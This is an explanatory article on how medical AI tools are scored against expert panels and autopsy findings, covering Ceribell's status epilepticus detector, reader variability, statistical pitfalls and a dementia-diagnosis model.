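*AI‐Augmented EEG interpretation*, a conference abstract by Ménétré, Rayatdoost and colleagues, describes a model for patients who have just had a first suspected seizure. Most of the researchers work for the company dEEGtal Insights. The team labelled each patient as having epilepsy or not after two years of standardised follow-up, so the label doesn't depend on recording an attack on video. The label can still be wrong, for example if a patient with epilepsy takes medication and has no further seizures in that time.

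The model also isn't independent of expert readers, because its inputs include discharges that experts have marked. The researchers tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on part of the group and testing it on the rest, so the results may not carry over to other hospitals. Ryvlin, Beniczky and colleagues (2026) still call for prospective studies of SCORE-AI's effect in practice, especially in poorer countries with few neurologists. Several of SCORE-AI's developers helped write their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*.

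## Status epilepticus: one AI scored against different panels of neurologists

Status epilepticus is a seizure that the brain's normal mechanisms fail to stop. According to *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring*, it can cause lasting brain damage or death if it goes on too long. The convulsive form is visible at the bedside, but a critically ill patient with electrographic status epilepticus (ESE) may only seem confused or be in a coma, and doctors then need an EEG to detect the seizure. Because doctors diagnose ESE from the EEG pattern itself, researchers can't check a disputed reading against a recorded attack, as they sometimes can with a routine EEG.

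The California company Ceribell sells a 10-electrode headband that records an EEG at the bedside, and an AI called Clarity that searches the recording for seizures. A missed case can lead to avoidable brain injury, and doctors may respond to a false alarm by giving strong drugs to a patient who doesn't need them.

### What counts as ESE

For a diagnosis of electrographic status epilepticus (ESE), the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society (ACNS) requires a seizure of at least 10 continuous minutes, or seizures that fill at least 20% of any 60-minute period, as the FDA (2023) noted when it cleared Ceribell's software for diagnosing ESE. Five continuous minutes are enough if the patient has convulsions on both sides of the body, according to *Electroencephalography for prognostication of outcome in adults with severe herpes simplex encephalitis*.

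According to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, the society also defines a seizure on the EEG as discharges that average more than 2.5 per second for at least 10 seconds, or any pattern that definitely evolves and lasts at least 10 seconds. Slower discharges, at just over 1 to 2.5 per second, fall on the ictal–interictal continuum, a grey zone between seizure and non-seizure that *Rethinking the electrographical boundaries of status epilepticus* discusses.

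Small differences in measurement can therefore change the diagnosis. A reader who counts 2.6 discharges a second sees a seizure, but one who counts 2.4 may not. Two readers who agree about the pattern can still disagree about ESE if one marks the end of the seizure at 11 minutes and the other at nine.

### Seven readers and 604 recordings

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of readers affects the AI's score. The researchers collected 604 Ceribell recordings from adults in three American hospital systems, with a median length of about three hours. Five neurologists independently read all 604, and two more read 382 of them. All seven had specialist training in EEG and regularly read Ceribell recordings. They saw no clinical information, because the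 AI had none. The researchers had no follow-up data, so they could measure the AI's agreement with a majority of experts but not with the true diagnosis.

The readers stated whether each recording met the ACNS criteria. The AI raised an alert if it detected seizures of the length the ACNS requires, or if it estimated that seizure activity filled at least 90% of any five-minute window. Since 90% of five minutes is only four and a half minutes, the alert rule itself may have caused some false alarms.

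A majority of the readers found ESE in eight recordings (1.3%). They found shorter seizures in 14, highly epileptiform patterns in 40, other findings in 26 and no epileptiform abnormality in 487. The remaining 29 had no majority label. The AI flagged 43 recordings, including seven of the eight with ESE, which gives a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 93.9%.

At least five of the study's 15 authors have worked for Ceribell, the recordings came from the company's database, and it owns the neurologists' reviews. It also funded *Impact of Inter-rater Variability When Determining Presence of Electrographic Status Epilepticus* (Dorriz, Johung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the first 222 recordings. The company has a direct financial interest in the results. NeurologyLive's *Ceribell status epilepticus software receives FDA clearance with CMS NTAP coverage included* reports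 that Medicare, the American public insurer, agreed to pay up to $913.90 extra per eligible patient for the software that diagnoses ESE. However, Alsherbini and colleagues published every reader's scores, so others can check much of their analysis.

### Taking a reader off the panel

Individual readers' sensitivity ranged from 12.5% to 100% when measured against the majority vote of the full panel. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages. Readers 3 and 7 saw only 382 recordings, which included five of the eight cases.

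| Reader | Recordings called ESE | Cases found, full panel | Cases found, panel without this reader | AI, panel without this reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 91 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 17 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

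Reader 2 diagnosed ESE once in 604 recordings, and reader 4 did so about 91 times.

The full-panel scores favour the readers because each reader helped decide the labels. If four readers split two against two, the fifth reader's answer becomes the label and counts as correct. Leave-one-out scoring prevents this by comparing each reader with the majority of the others. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 75% to 60% when Alsherbini and colleagues scored them this way. Dorriz and colleagues had seen a similar effect with three-reader panels. Readers on the panel averaged 67 to 76% sensitivity, depending on the panel, while readers outside it averaged as little as 12.5%.

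Removing a reader also makes the label stricter, because a majority is three votes with either five or four readers, and a tie counts as negative. Without reader 4, only three of the eight cases remained, so the other five had depended on that reader's vote. Every case lost this way is one the removed reader had called ESE, and it changes from a correct detection to a false alarm. If ties had counted as positive, these cases would still have counted as ESE, but so would some that the removed reader had cleared. The published figures therefore can't show how much of the fall comes from the treatment of ties.

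The AI's median sensitivity rose from 87.5% to 100%, although its answers did not change. The scores show that its only miss was a recording that readers 1, 4, 5 and 6 had called ESE and the other three had not. Removing any one of those four readers tied the vote, so the recording counted as negative and the AI's answer became correct. The paper's abstract describes the 100% as sensitivity against the group majority, but the AI's sensitivity against the full group was 87.5%.

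Alsherbini and colleagues report that the AI was significantly more sensitive than the readers (p = 0.039). Its sensitivity was higher than that of five readers and equal to that of the other two, but all seven comparisons use the same eight cases. The AI also raised more false alarms than most readers. When both were scored against the panel that excluded reader 6, for example, reader 6 found three of four cases with 14 false alarms, and the AI found all four with 39. The AI may be better at recognising ESE, or it may just have a lower threshold for calling it.

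### Ten panels of three

EEG studies have traditionally accepted a diagnosis if two of three experts agree on it. Alsherbini and colleagues formed such panels from the five neurologists who had read every recording. The panels identified between four and 18 cases of ESE in the same 604 recordings, with a median of ten. The AI's median sensitivity was 71.4%, compared with 50% for the readers outside the panel. Its median specificity was 93.9%, compared with 98.4% for those readers.

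The choice of three readers can change the count so much because some readers diagnosed ESE far more often than others. On a panel with reader 2, who almost never diagnosed it, both of the other readers usually have to agree before a recording counts as positive. On a panel with reader 4, who diagnosed it often, one other vote may be enough. A study that had recruited only three of these neurologists would have reported a single case count, and nobody could have seen how much it depended on which three were chosen.

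The paper gives p < 0.001 for the differences between the AI and the readers, based on 5,000 random draws. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because five readers can form only ten different panels of three, and repeated draws add no new readers or cases.

Alsherbini and colleagues also note that the AI's specificity varied less than the readers'. This is largely because the AI flagged the same 43 recordings whichever panel supplied the labels, so with 4 to 18 positive cases its specificity had to lie between about 93% and 96%. The readers' scores varied more because different readers were scored against each panel. The researchers suggest that a stable AI could serve as a reference for identifying readers with unusual judgments, but acknowledge that consistency is no advantage if the AI consistently overcalls or undercalls.

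Panel choice also matters in breast-cancer pathology. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that scores HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment. Twenty pathologists scored 200 cases with and without the AI, and a separate panel of five experts supplied the reference scores. The AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on who was on that panel.

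### Too few positive cases

Even if all eight majority labels were correct, seven detections out of eight would be weak evidence of the AI's sensitivity, because the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 99.7%. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within about ten percentage points would require around 35 cases. At a prevalence of 1.3%, that means reading more than 2,600 recordings.

The AI's PPV was 7 out of 43, or 16%, with an interval of 7 to 31%. About five of every six alerts were false by the majority's standard. The abstract reports the specificity, which looks much better at about 94% because the 36 false alarms were only 6% of the 596 negative recordings.

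Other evaluations also had few cases. The FDA cleared the software based on data from 350 patients at six hospitals, labelled by majority vote among neurologists. Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues tested a newer version of Clarity on 1,340 recordings in *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus*. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) describes a study of a similar seizure-burden estimator at three Yale-affiliated hospitals, which used agreement between two of three reviewers as the reference.

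| Evaluation | ESE cases found | Sensitivity (95% interval) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | 10 of 10 | 100% (69–100%) | 32% |
| Alsherbini and colleagues | 7 of 8 | 87.5% (47–99.7%) | 16% |
| Parvizi and colleagues | 24 of 25 | 96% (80–99.9%) | about 26% |
| Yale study, in Practical Neurology | 3 of 7 | 43% (10–82%) | 33% |

The newer version has the strongest evidence of high sensitivity, but five of the six researchers who tested it worked for Ceribell. They also used a looser definition, which required seizures to fill only four and a half minutes of any five-minute window. The Yale figures are for an alert threshold of more than 90% seizure burden, without the additional rule based on the ACNS durations. The difference between 43% and 96% may come from the definitions, readers, patients or software, and partly from chance.

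### Disputed recordings

Alsherbini and colleagues also scored the AI only on recordings where the experts largely agreed, as Li and colleagues did in their test of SCORE-AI. They kept the 582 recordings on which at least 80% of readers agreed about whether ESE was present. The 22 recordings they excluded were only 3.6% of the total but included six of the eight positive cases.

The AI detected both remaining cases, for a sensitivity of 100% (interval 16 to 100%). Its specificity rose slightly, to 95.2%. It still raised 28 false alarms, so its PPV fell to 2 out of 30, or 7%.

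Subtracting these results from the full results shows that the AI flagged 13 of the 22 disputed recordings (59%), compared with 30 of the other 582 (5%). It flagged eight of the 16 disputed recordings that the majority called negative. The AI disagreed with the majority most often on the recordings that divided the neurologists, which are the cases where a doctor would most want help.

Another evaluation, *Accuracy of Clarity machine learning algorithm in detecting status epilepticus*, reports figures for 164 recordings on which all three readers agreed. Eight (5%) had ESE, and the AI's specificity was 98% and its PPV 70%. The PPV is higher partly because of prevalence, but at the same prevalence a specificity of 94% would have given a PPV of only about 43%. The easier set of recordings may account for much of the remaining difference, although the patients and readers could also have differed.

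*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers always report how much data they discard when they require unanimous labels. In the paper's simulations, adding readers or lowering their agreement increased the amount discarded. The Ceribell figures suggest reporting this amount separately for positive cases, because discarding a small share of all cases can remove most of the positive ones when a disease is rare.

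Alsherbini and colleagues instead counted the 29 recordings with no majority label as negative for ESE. This follows from the majority rule, since no majority diagnosed ESE in any of them. It also has little effect on specificity, because the study had nearly 600 negative recordings. The effect on sensitivity could be larger. If three of the 29 were ESE and the AI had missed them, its sensitivity would fall from 87.5% to 7 out of 11, or 64%. If it had flagged all three, sensitivity would rise to 91%.

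### Were the false alarms useful?

Alsherbini and colleagues argue that most of the 36 false alarms were clinically useful. They say that no reader found epileptiform activity in two of the recordings, and that the other 34 had important abnormalities. Their list covers only 33 of those 34: three with short seizures, 17 with highly epileptiform patterns and 13 with significant slowing of the brain's rhythm.

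The argument is reasonable for some of these patients, since a neurologist would probably want to know about a short seizure even if it didn't meet the criteria for ESE. But it changes what counts as a correct alert after the results are known. It also lowers the standard of proof, because a finding by any one reader is enough, whereas the accuracy figures require a majority. Slowing is an especially weak justification, since the paper groups recordings that show it with normal ones, as having no epileptiform abnormality.

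If the researchers count other abnormalities as successes when the AI flags them, they also have to count them as misses when it doesn't. The table below counts them both ways, assuming that the short seizures and highly epileptiform patterns among the alerts were majority findings.

| What the AI is supposed to detect | Positive recordings | Flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESE | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 16% |
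| ESE or shorter seizures | 22 | 10 | 45% | 23% |
| ESE, shorter seizures or highly epileptiform patterns | 62 | 27 | 44% | 63% |

With the widest definition, most alerts are correct, but the AI misses more than half of the abnormal recordings. The Yale study had a similar result. Adding "possible" ESE to the target raised the PPV from 33% to 78% but lowered sensitivity from 43% to 29%.

The FDA cleared the software to diagnose ESE only, and its summary states that the software doesn't replace a clinician's review for other abnormal patterns. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how staff respond. An alert that prompts a neurologist to review an abnormal EEG may well help the patient. If staff treat the alert as a diagnosis, the same patient could receive stronger drugs unnecessarily, a danger that Alsherbini and colleagues describe.

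### Gwet's AC1 when a finding is rare

Alsherbini and colleagues report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.67 for the five readers and 0.68 for all seven. They calculated both values across all the labels a recording could receive, such as ESE, seizure or normal, and only for recordings with a majority label, so the values are a poor measure of how well the readers agreed on ESE.

An AC1 for ESE alone could also mislead. Suppose two readers each diagnose ESE in eight of the 604 recordings but never in the same one. They agree on the other 588, or 97.4%. Chance agreement under AC1 is only 2.6% here, so their AC1 is 0.97, even though they disagree about every recording that either one diagnosed as ESE. Their kappa is slightly below zero.

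Kljajic and colleagues found the same weakness using simulated seizure labels. When non-seizure samples outnumbered seizure samples by 50 to one, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even if one set of labels missed every seizure in the other, while kappa fell to about zero.

The choice of coefficient also matters when researchers claim that an AI performs as well as an expert. Kljajic and colleagues compared several tests of such claims on simulated panels that mixed experts with less reliable readers. In the most successful test, the researcher calculates agreement among the human readers, then replaces each reader in turn with the AI and recalculates the agreement. The AI passes if the average agreement doesn't fall by more than a margin based on the uncertainty in the human agreement.

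With Fleiss' kappa, this test scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for telling experts from non-experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With AC1, it scored only 0.80 and 0.85 when seizures were rare. A test that required the AI to match just one human reader scored about 0.66, no better than passing every candidate. That test would be especially weak in the Ceribell study, because reader 2 found only one of the eight cases. Alsherbini and colleagues didn't try replacing readers with the AI, so we can't tell from their results whether it would pass the stronger test.

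### Estimating readers' errors without a known truth

Majority voting gives reader 2 and reader 4 equal weight, although they have different standards. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each reader's error rates from where the readers agree and disagree, without knowing the true diagnoses. Latent class analysis applies the same idea to diagnostic tests, where the "latent" class is the unobserved true diagnosis, such as ESE or no ESE. Researchers can include an AI as one of the tests and estimate its accuracy too.

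In a simple example, 100 of 1,000 recordings show ESE. Three readers each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and they make errors independently. The researcher sees only how many readers said "ESE" for each recording.

| Readers who say "ESE" | Recordings | Of which really ESE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 51 |
| 2 | 63 | 38 |
| 1 | 228 | 10 |
| 0 | 657 | 1 |

The calculation can start from the majority vote, which labels about 115 recordings positive. If these labels were correct, prevalence would be 11.5%, the readers' average sensitivity 82% and their specificity 91%. The researcher uses these estimates to calculate the probability of ESE for each recording. With two votes out of three, the formula is

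P(ESE) = p·Se²·(1−Se) / [p·Se²·(1−Se) + (1−p)·(1−Sp)²·Sp]

where p is the estimated prevalence, and Se and Sp are the readers' estimated sensitivity and specificity. The answer is about 70%, so each such recording now counts as 0.7 of a case instead of a whole one. The researcher recalculates prevalence and the error rates from these fractions, then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. They settle at the true values of 10%, 80% and 90%, and the probability for two votes settles at 61%.

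The full method allows each reader to have different error rates, so one reliable reader can outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose one reader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and two others each have 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At 10% prevalence, a recording that only the better reader calls ESE has a 66% chance of being ESE. If only the other two call it ESE, the chance is 29%. A majority vote would choose the less likely answer in both cases.

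Without further information, this method needs at least three readers. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and seven of the pattern counts can vary freely once the total is fixed. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity.

This works only if the readers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 50 of the 900 recordings without ESE contain a grey-zone pattern that all three readers mistake for ESE, and nothing else changes. The number of recordings with three votes rises from 52 to 102, and the model counts most of the extra 50 as ESE, because three readers with independent errors would almost never all make the same mistake.

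| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 14% |
| Readers' sensitivity | 80% | 89% |
| Readers' specificity | 85% | 90% |

The model fits the counts perfectly, so nothing in the data shows that all three estimates are too high. An AI trained on labels from similar readers might flag the same 50 recordings, and the model would count those false alarms as correct detections.

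More readers provide more patterns, which makes it possible to estimate some shared errors. But the researcher still has to assume how the errors are related, and Olayinka notes that this choice can greatly change the estimated sensitivity and specificity. His analysis of breast-cancer slides estimated how often an AI would agree with a new pathologist similar to the five in the study. The estimate was 53% in a model that didn't use the AI's answers to estimate how the pathologists behave, and 58% in one that assumed the same cell nuclei were hard for both the AI and the pathologists to detect. Across a wider range of assumptions and selections of slides, the estimates ran from 41% to 65%. A model of this kind would also have a problem in the Ceribell study, because a handful of likely cases provide very little information about the sensitivity of seven readers.

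Researchers can make these models more reliable by adding cases with better-established answers. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used a related model to combine 496,377 judgments of skin images by 933 medical crowd workers. The study screened the workers with a few hundred images that experts had already judged, and medical experts reviewed a sample of the results. For ESE, better-established answers could come from full EEGs, later recordings and patients' responses to treatment, none of which Alsherbini and colleagues had.

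## Causes of dementia: neurologists' diagnoses checked at autopsy

Dementia is a decline in memory or thinking severe enough to disrupt daily life. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause. Others include damage to the brain's blood vessels (vascular dementia), Lewy body disease and frontotemporal dementia. Their symptoms overlap, and one person can have several at once. Doctors infer the cause from the patient's history, an examination, cognitive tests and usually a brain scan. For some patients, a pathologist examines the brain after death, so researchers can compare the neurologists' diagnoses with the disease found at autopsy.

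### How a panel reaches a diagnosis

Alkhodair, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *High inter-rater reliability in consensus diagnoses and overall assessment*, describe how participants are diagnosed in the Asian Cohort for Alzheimer's Disease, which recruits Asian Americans and Canadians at seven sites. A staff member first tests the participant's memory, language and daily functioning. At least two clinicians experienced in dementia then meet with a staff member who did the testing. The clinicians decide whether the participant is cognitively normal, has dementia, or has mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that leaves daily life largely intact. For a sample of participants, two reviewers from outside the site check that the diagnosis fits the scores.

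To measure consistency, Alkhodair and colleagues gave 42 approved diagnoses, six from each site, to two further reviewers. The reviewers accepted 37 of them (88%), and kappa was 0.835. In four of the five disputed cases, a reviewer favored MCI over the site's diagnosis of normal cognition. In the fifth, a reviewer favored MCI over probable Alzheimer's disease. After discussing the cases with the reviewers, the sites changed all five diagnoses to MCI. The first outside reviewers had approved the original diagnoses partly because they assumed that the site had information the form didn't show.

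The new reviewers also saw the site's diagnosis and only had to say whether they agreed, so the kappa is probably higher than it would be for independent readings. In a 1994 study, Blacker and colleagues had clinicians at three academic centres diagnose 60 written case summaries before any discussion. Kappa was only 0.51 for whether the patient had Alzheimer's disease. All 60 patients had dementia and the clinicians had to name the cause, which is a different question.

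Many AI studies take their labels from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools records from American research centres. According to *Characteristics of patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer's disease and their medication use*, a consensus panel makes the diagnosis at some centres and a single physician makes it at others.

### What pathologists find

Clinicians can agree on a diagnosis that an autopsy later shows to be wrong. In a study by Blacker and colleagues, autopsies had shown that 40 of the 60 patients had Alzheimer's disease. The clinicians' diagnoses were 81% sensitive and 73% specific before they discussed each disputed case, and 83% sensitive and 84% specific afterward. The discussion mainly helped them rule out Alzheimer's disease, but only 20 patients didn't have it, so the gain amounts to about two people.

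Pathologists recognise Alzheimer's disease by plaques of amyloid protein between the nerve cells and tangles of tau protein inside them. They grade how dense the plaques are and how far the tangles have spread, using Braak stages 0 to VI for the tangles. Beach, Monsell and colleagues compared these grades with the diagnoses that 919 people with dementia had received at NACC's centres (*Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, 2012). The counts below are from a presentation of the same study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease*. They use a common threshold for Alzheimer's pathology of at least moderate plaque density and Braak stage III or higher.

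| Diagnosis in life | Alzheimer's pathology | No Alzheimer's pathology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable or possible Alzheimer's | 511 | 137 | 648 |
| Another cause | 107 | 164 | 271 |
| Total | 618 | 301 | 919 |

The clinicians diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in 82.7% of the people with the pathology but correctly ruled it out in only 54.5% of those without it. Their PPV was 79%, only 12 percentage points higher than if they had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in everyone, since 67% of the people had the pathology.

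Other American and Brazilian data give similar results. Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia*, analysed 6,363 NACC autopsies. Of 4,557 people whose doctors had diagnosed probable Alzheimer's dementia, 919 (20%) did not have Alzheimer's pathology. The share was 7% when symptoms began before age 65 and 24% when they began later, since more diseases can cause memory loss in old age. In 287 Brazilians with dementia, clinical diagnosis was 83% sensitive and 47% specific, according to *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*.

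Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found a much higher specificity in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, which compared hospital diagnoses with autopsies of 455 people from a Munich brain bank. For Alzheimer's disease, sensitivity was 77.3% and specificity 89.5%. The higher specificity does not necessarily mean that German doctors were better at ruling out Alzheimer's. Of the 323 people without it, 146 had Huntington's disease, motor neuron disease or one of two other disorders that mainly affect movement, and doctors seldom confuse these with Alzheimer's. The researchers also left out people whose main disease was vascular. If a patient had received several diagnoses over the years, they counted the correct one whenever a doctor had made it.

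Such differences help explain why sensitivity ranged from 41% to 100% (median 87%) and specificity from 37% to 100% (median 58%) in the 25 earlier studies that Beach and colleagues reviewed.

Diagnosis is harder at the early stage that screening is meant to catch. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* compares autopsy results with the diagnosis at each patient's first visit at a given stage. Among patients with Alzheimer's disease at autopsy, alone or combined with Lewy body disease, clinicians had identified 516 of 850 (61%) when symptoms were very mild and 929 of 1,050 (88%) when dementia was mild.

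### An AI trained on clinical diagnoses

Xue, Kowshik and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*, built a model that estimates how likely a person is to have normal cognition, MCI or dementia, and how likely each of ten causes is. They used data on 51,269 people from nine cohorts, 45,349 of them from NACC. The model can use medical history, medication, cognitive tests, daily functioning and MRI scans. During training, the researchers hid random parts of each record so the model would learn to work with incomplete data.

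The labels were the cohorts' clinical diagnoses. The model had an AUC of 0.94 for separating normal cognition, MCI and dementia in people it had not been trained on. Its AUC was lower, at 0.68, in the Framingham Heart Study, a community cohort with 94% fewer of the input items than NACC.

Xue and colleagues tested the ten causes only on NACC data. The AUC was 0.96 with all the causes pooled and 0.91 with each cause weighted equally. Another measure, roughly the average PPV across sensitivity levels, was 0.70 pooled but 0.36 with equal weights. The difference comes from the rare causes, whose low prevalence keeps their PPV low.

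The labels also weren't independent of the inputs, because clinicians had based their diagnoses on much of the same information that the model received, including the cognitive tests and reports of daily functioning. One of the inputs that most influenced its predictions of normal cognition was the person's "cognitive status based on the neuropsychological exam", which is already close to a diagnosis. A high AUC shows that the model can reproduce the clinicians' diagnoses from their evidence. This could be useful where specialists are scarce, but only if someone there can provide the same evidence.

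### Twelve neurologists and 100 cases

Xue and colleagues then asked 12 neurologists to review 100 NACC cases: 15 people with normal cognition, 15 with MCI and seven for each of the ten causes of dementia. The neurologists read each person's file and MRI scans and rated every possible diagnosis from 0 to 100. They didn't meet the patients. One neurologist remarked that the files left out when symptoms began and how fast they progressed, which often helps to identify the cause.

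The researchers averaged each neurologist's score with the model's probability, and the AUC of the combined scores was on average 26.25% higher than that of the neurologists alone. The paper calls these combined results "AI-augmented" neurologists, but none of the neurologists saw the model's answers. In practice, a neurologist might ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one, as some of the students in the knee X-ray study did.

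The 26.25% is also a relative increase, so an AUC of 0.70 would rise to 0.88. The largest gains were 73% for prion disease, a rare and rapidly fatal brain disease, and 72% for traumatic brain injury. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the neurologists' average AUC for each of these conditions can't have been above 0.58, barely better than guessing. Prion disease made up 7% of the test cases but only 0.5% of the people with dementia in the whole dataset (114 of 22,063). It counts as much as Alzheimer's disease in the average gain, which is therefore a poor guide to how much the model would help with a typical patient.

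It is unclear how the model detected prion disease. Several neurologists looked for it on diffusion MRI, a type of scan that the researchers had left out of the model's training data. The model must have used other information, which might not be present in another hospital's records.

The scoring also favoured the model, because the reference labels were NACC diagnoses and the model had learned from tens of thousands of these. When a neurologist and the NACC centre disagreed about a patient, the neurologist lost marks even if the centre was wrong. Scoring against autopsy results would have avoided this, but the researchers would have had to choose the 100 cases from people who had died.

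### The comparison with post-mortem findings

Xue and colleagues had autopsy results for some participants, who had been diagnosed within about three years of death. The model gave significantly higher probabilities of Alzheimer's disease to people with plaques and tangles than to people without. It also gave higher probabilities of vascular dementia to people with small old strokes, and of frontotemporal dementia to those with deposits of TDP-43, a protein linked to that disease. In living patients, its probabilities were higher when PET scans showed amyloid or tau.

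These are differences between group averages, and the paper reports no sensitivity or specificity against pathology. A model that merely copied the clinicians would pass the same test. In the data from Beach and colleagues, clinicians had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in 83% of the people with the pathology and 46% of those without it. In a group that large, the difference is highly statistically significant, even though nearly half of the people without the pathology had the wrong label. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment* (Qiu, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar check of an earlier model by the same developers, using the autopsies of 110 people.

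### What a perfect copy of the labels would score

A model that reproduced every clinical label would have 100% sensitivity and specificity in a study that used those labels, but the same accuracy as the clinicians when checked against pathology. Beach and colleagues calculated the clinicians' accuracy for several definitions, four of which are shown here.

| Clinical label | Pathology required | Sensitivity | Specificity |
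|---|---|---|---|
| Probable Alzheimer's only | Moderate plaques, Braak III or higher | 70.9% | 70.8% |
| Probable or possible | Moderate plaques, Braak III or higher | 82.7% | 54.5% |
| Probable Alzheimer's only | Frequent plaques, Braak V or higher | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Probable or possible | Frequent plaques, Braak V or higher | 87.3% | 44.3% |

A real model matches its labels less closely. Suppose it has an apparent sensitivity and specificity of 90% against the labels in the second row, and its disagreements with them are unrelated to the pathology. The formula from the dental studies then gives a true sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.827 + 0.1 × 0.173, or 76%, and a true specificity of 54%.

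An AI that detected Alzheimer's pathology perfectly would score much worse against the clinical labels than one that copied the neurologists' diagnoses. It would flag 511 of the 648 people diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease and clear 164 of the other 271, for an apparent sensitivity of 79% and an apparent specificity of 61%. A developer who relied on these figures would choose the model that copied the diagnoses, even though it is worse at detecting the pathology.

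A model trained on clinical labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves, because training on thousands of records tends to cancel out individual doctors' mistakes. But the model will learn any mistake that most doctors make. One such mistake is probably diagnosing Alzheimer's in people who have LATE, a disease of old age that can cause very similar symptoms. Trudel and colleagues found LATE in 31% of the people with late-onset symptoms whose doctors had wrongly diagnosed Alzheimer's. Experts published clinical criteria for LATE only in 2025, after all of these patients had been assessed.

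Doctors also often miss Lewy body disease. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* reports that 1,020 of 8,188 people in NACC's autopsy data had Lewy bodies throughout the cortex, but doctors had diagnosed the disease in only 419 of them (41%). Most of the others had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease alone. Xue and colleagues say that their model is notably good at identifying Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease in the same person, a combination often recognised only at autopsy. However, they measured this against clinical labels, so the model got credit only for combined cases that doctors had already recognised.

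### The limits of autopsy as a reference

The specificities in the table apply only to people who already had dementia. Beach and colleagues excluded anyone without it, and Trudel and colleagues studied only people with a dementia diagnosis. Specificity could be much higher in a screening programme, which would test many healthy people, most of whom are easy to recognise as not having dementia. The people who reach autopsy are also unusual because they volunteered for research or donated their brains, often after attending a specialist centre. An uncommon disease may have been part of the reason. In the Munich series, 77 people had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare movement disorder, compared with 132 who had Alzheimer's disease. Verification bias can also distort the results if doctors' findings influence who has an autopsy.

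The delay between testing and autopsy is another problem. In the study by Trudel and colleagues, the last clinic visit was on average 22 months before death. A screening test might come a decade before death, since people with Alzheimer's disease in the Munich series lived for an average of 9.3 years after their first symptoms. Plaques and tangles can develop in that time, so a test that correctly found none could appear to have missed the disease.

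At autopsy, many brains contain more than one disease, so a single label can't describe them. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* includes 461 people with both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease who had a visit when their dementia was mild. Clinicians had diagnosed both diseases in only 27. In a smaller study, *Improving the identification of dementia with Lewy bodies*, clinicians recognised none of 22 such cases at the first assessment and five at the last. Vöglein and colleagues gave each brain one predominant diagnosis, so they did not count a doctor's correct diagnosis of the second disease.

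Finding a disease in the brain doesn't show that it caused the symptoms. Trudel and colleagues found damage from strokes or other vascular disease in 98% of the people with late-onset symptoms who had been wrongly diagnosed with Alzheimer's. After adjustment for age and sex, such damage was more common in the people whose diagnosis was right, so it may not explain the mistakes.

Many people with Alzheimer's pathology have no symptoms. *Ante-mortem cognitive trajectories associated with Aβ and tau biomarker profiles* covers 402 people with cerebrovascular disease whose brains had both plaques and tangles. At their last visit, 144 had dementia, 108 had milder impairment and 150 (37%) were cognitively normal. If autopsy were the reference, a memory test that correctly found those 150 people normal would be counted as missing 150 cases.

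Pathologists also have to decide how much pathology counts as disease. Beach and colleagues list 88 people with a clinical diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's whose plaques and tangles fell below the usual threshold. For 17 of them, the pathologist still gave Alzheimer's disease as the main diagnosis.

### Matching the reference to the question

Clinical diagnosis is a better reference than autopsy for a tool used to decide who should see a specialist, because an autopsy can't establish whether a person's thinking had declined enough to need attention. A short cognitive test is a narrower reference, since it shows only whether the person would score below a cut-off. A tool used to pick candidates for anti-amyloid drugs needs a reference that shows whether amyloid is present, and clinical diagnosis is too often wrong about that.

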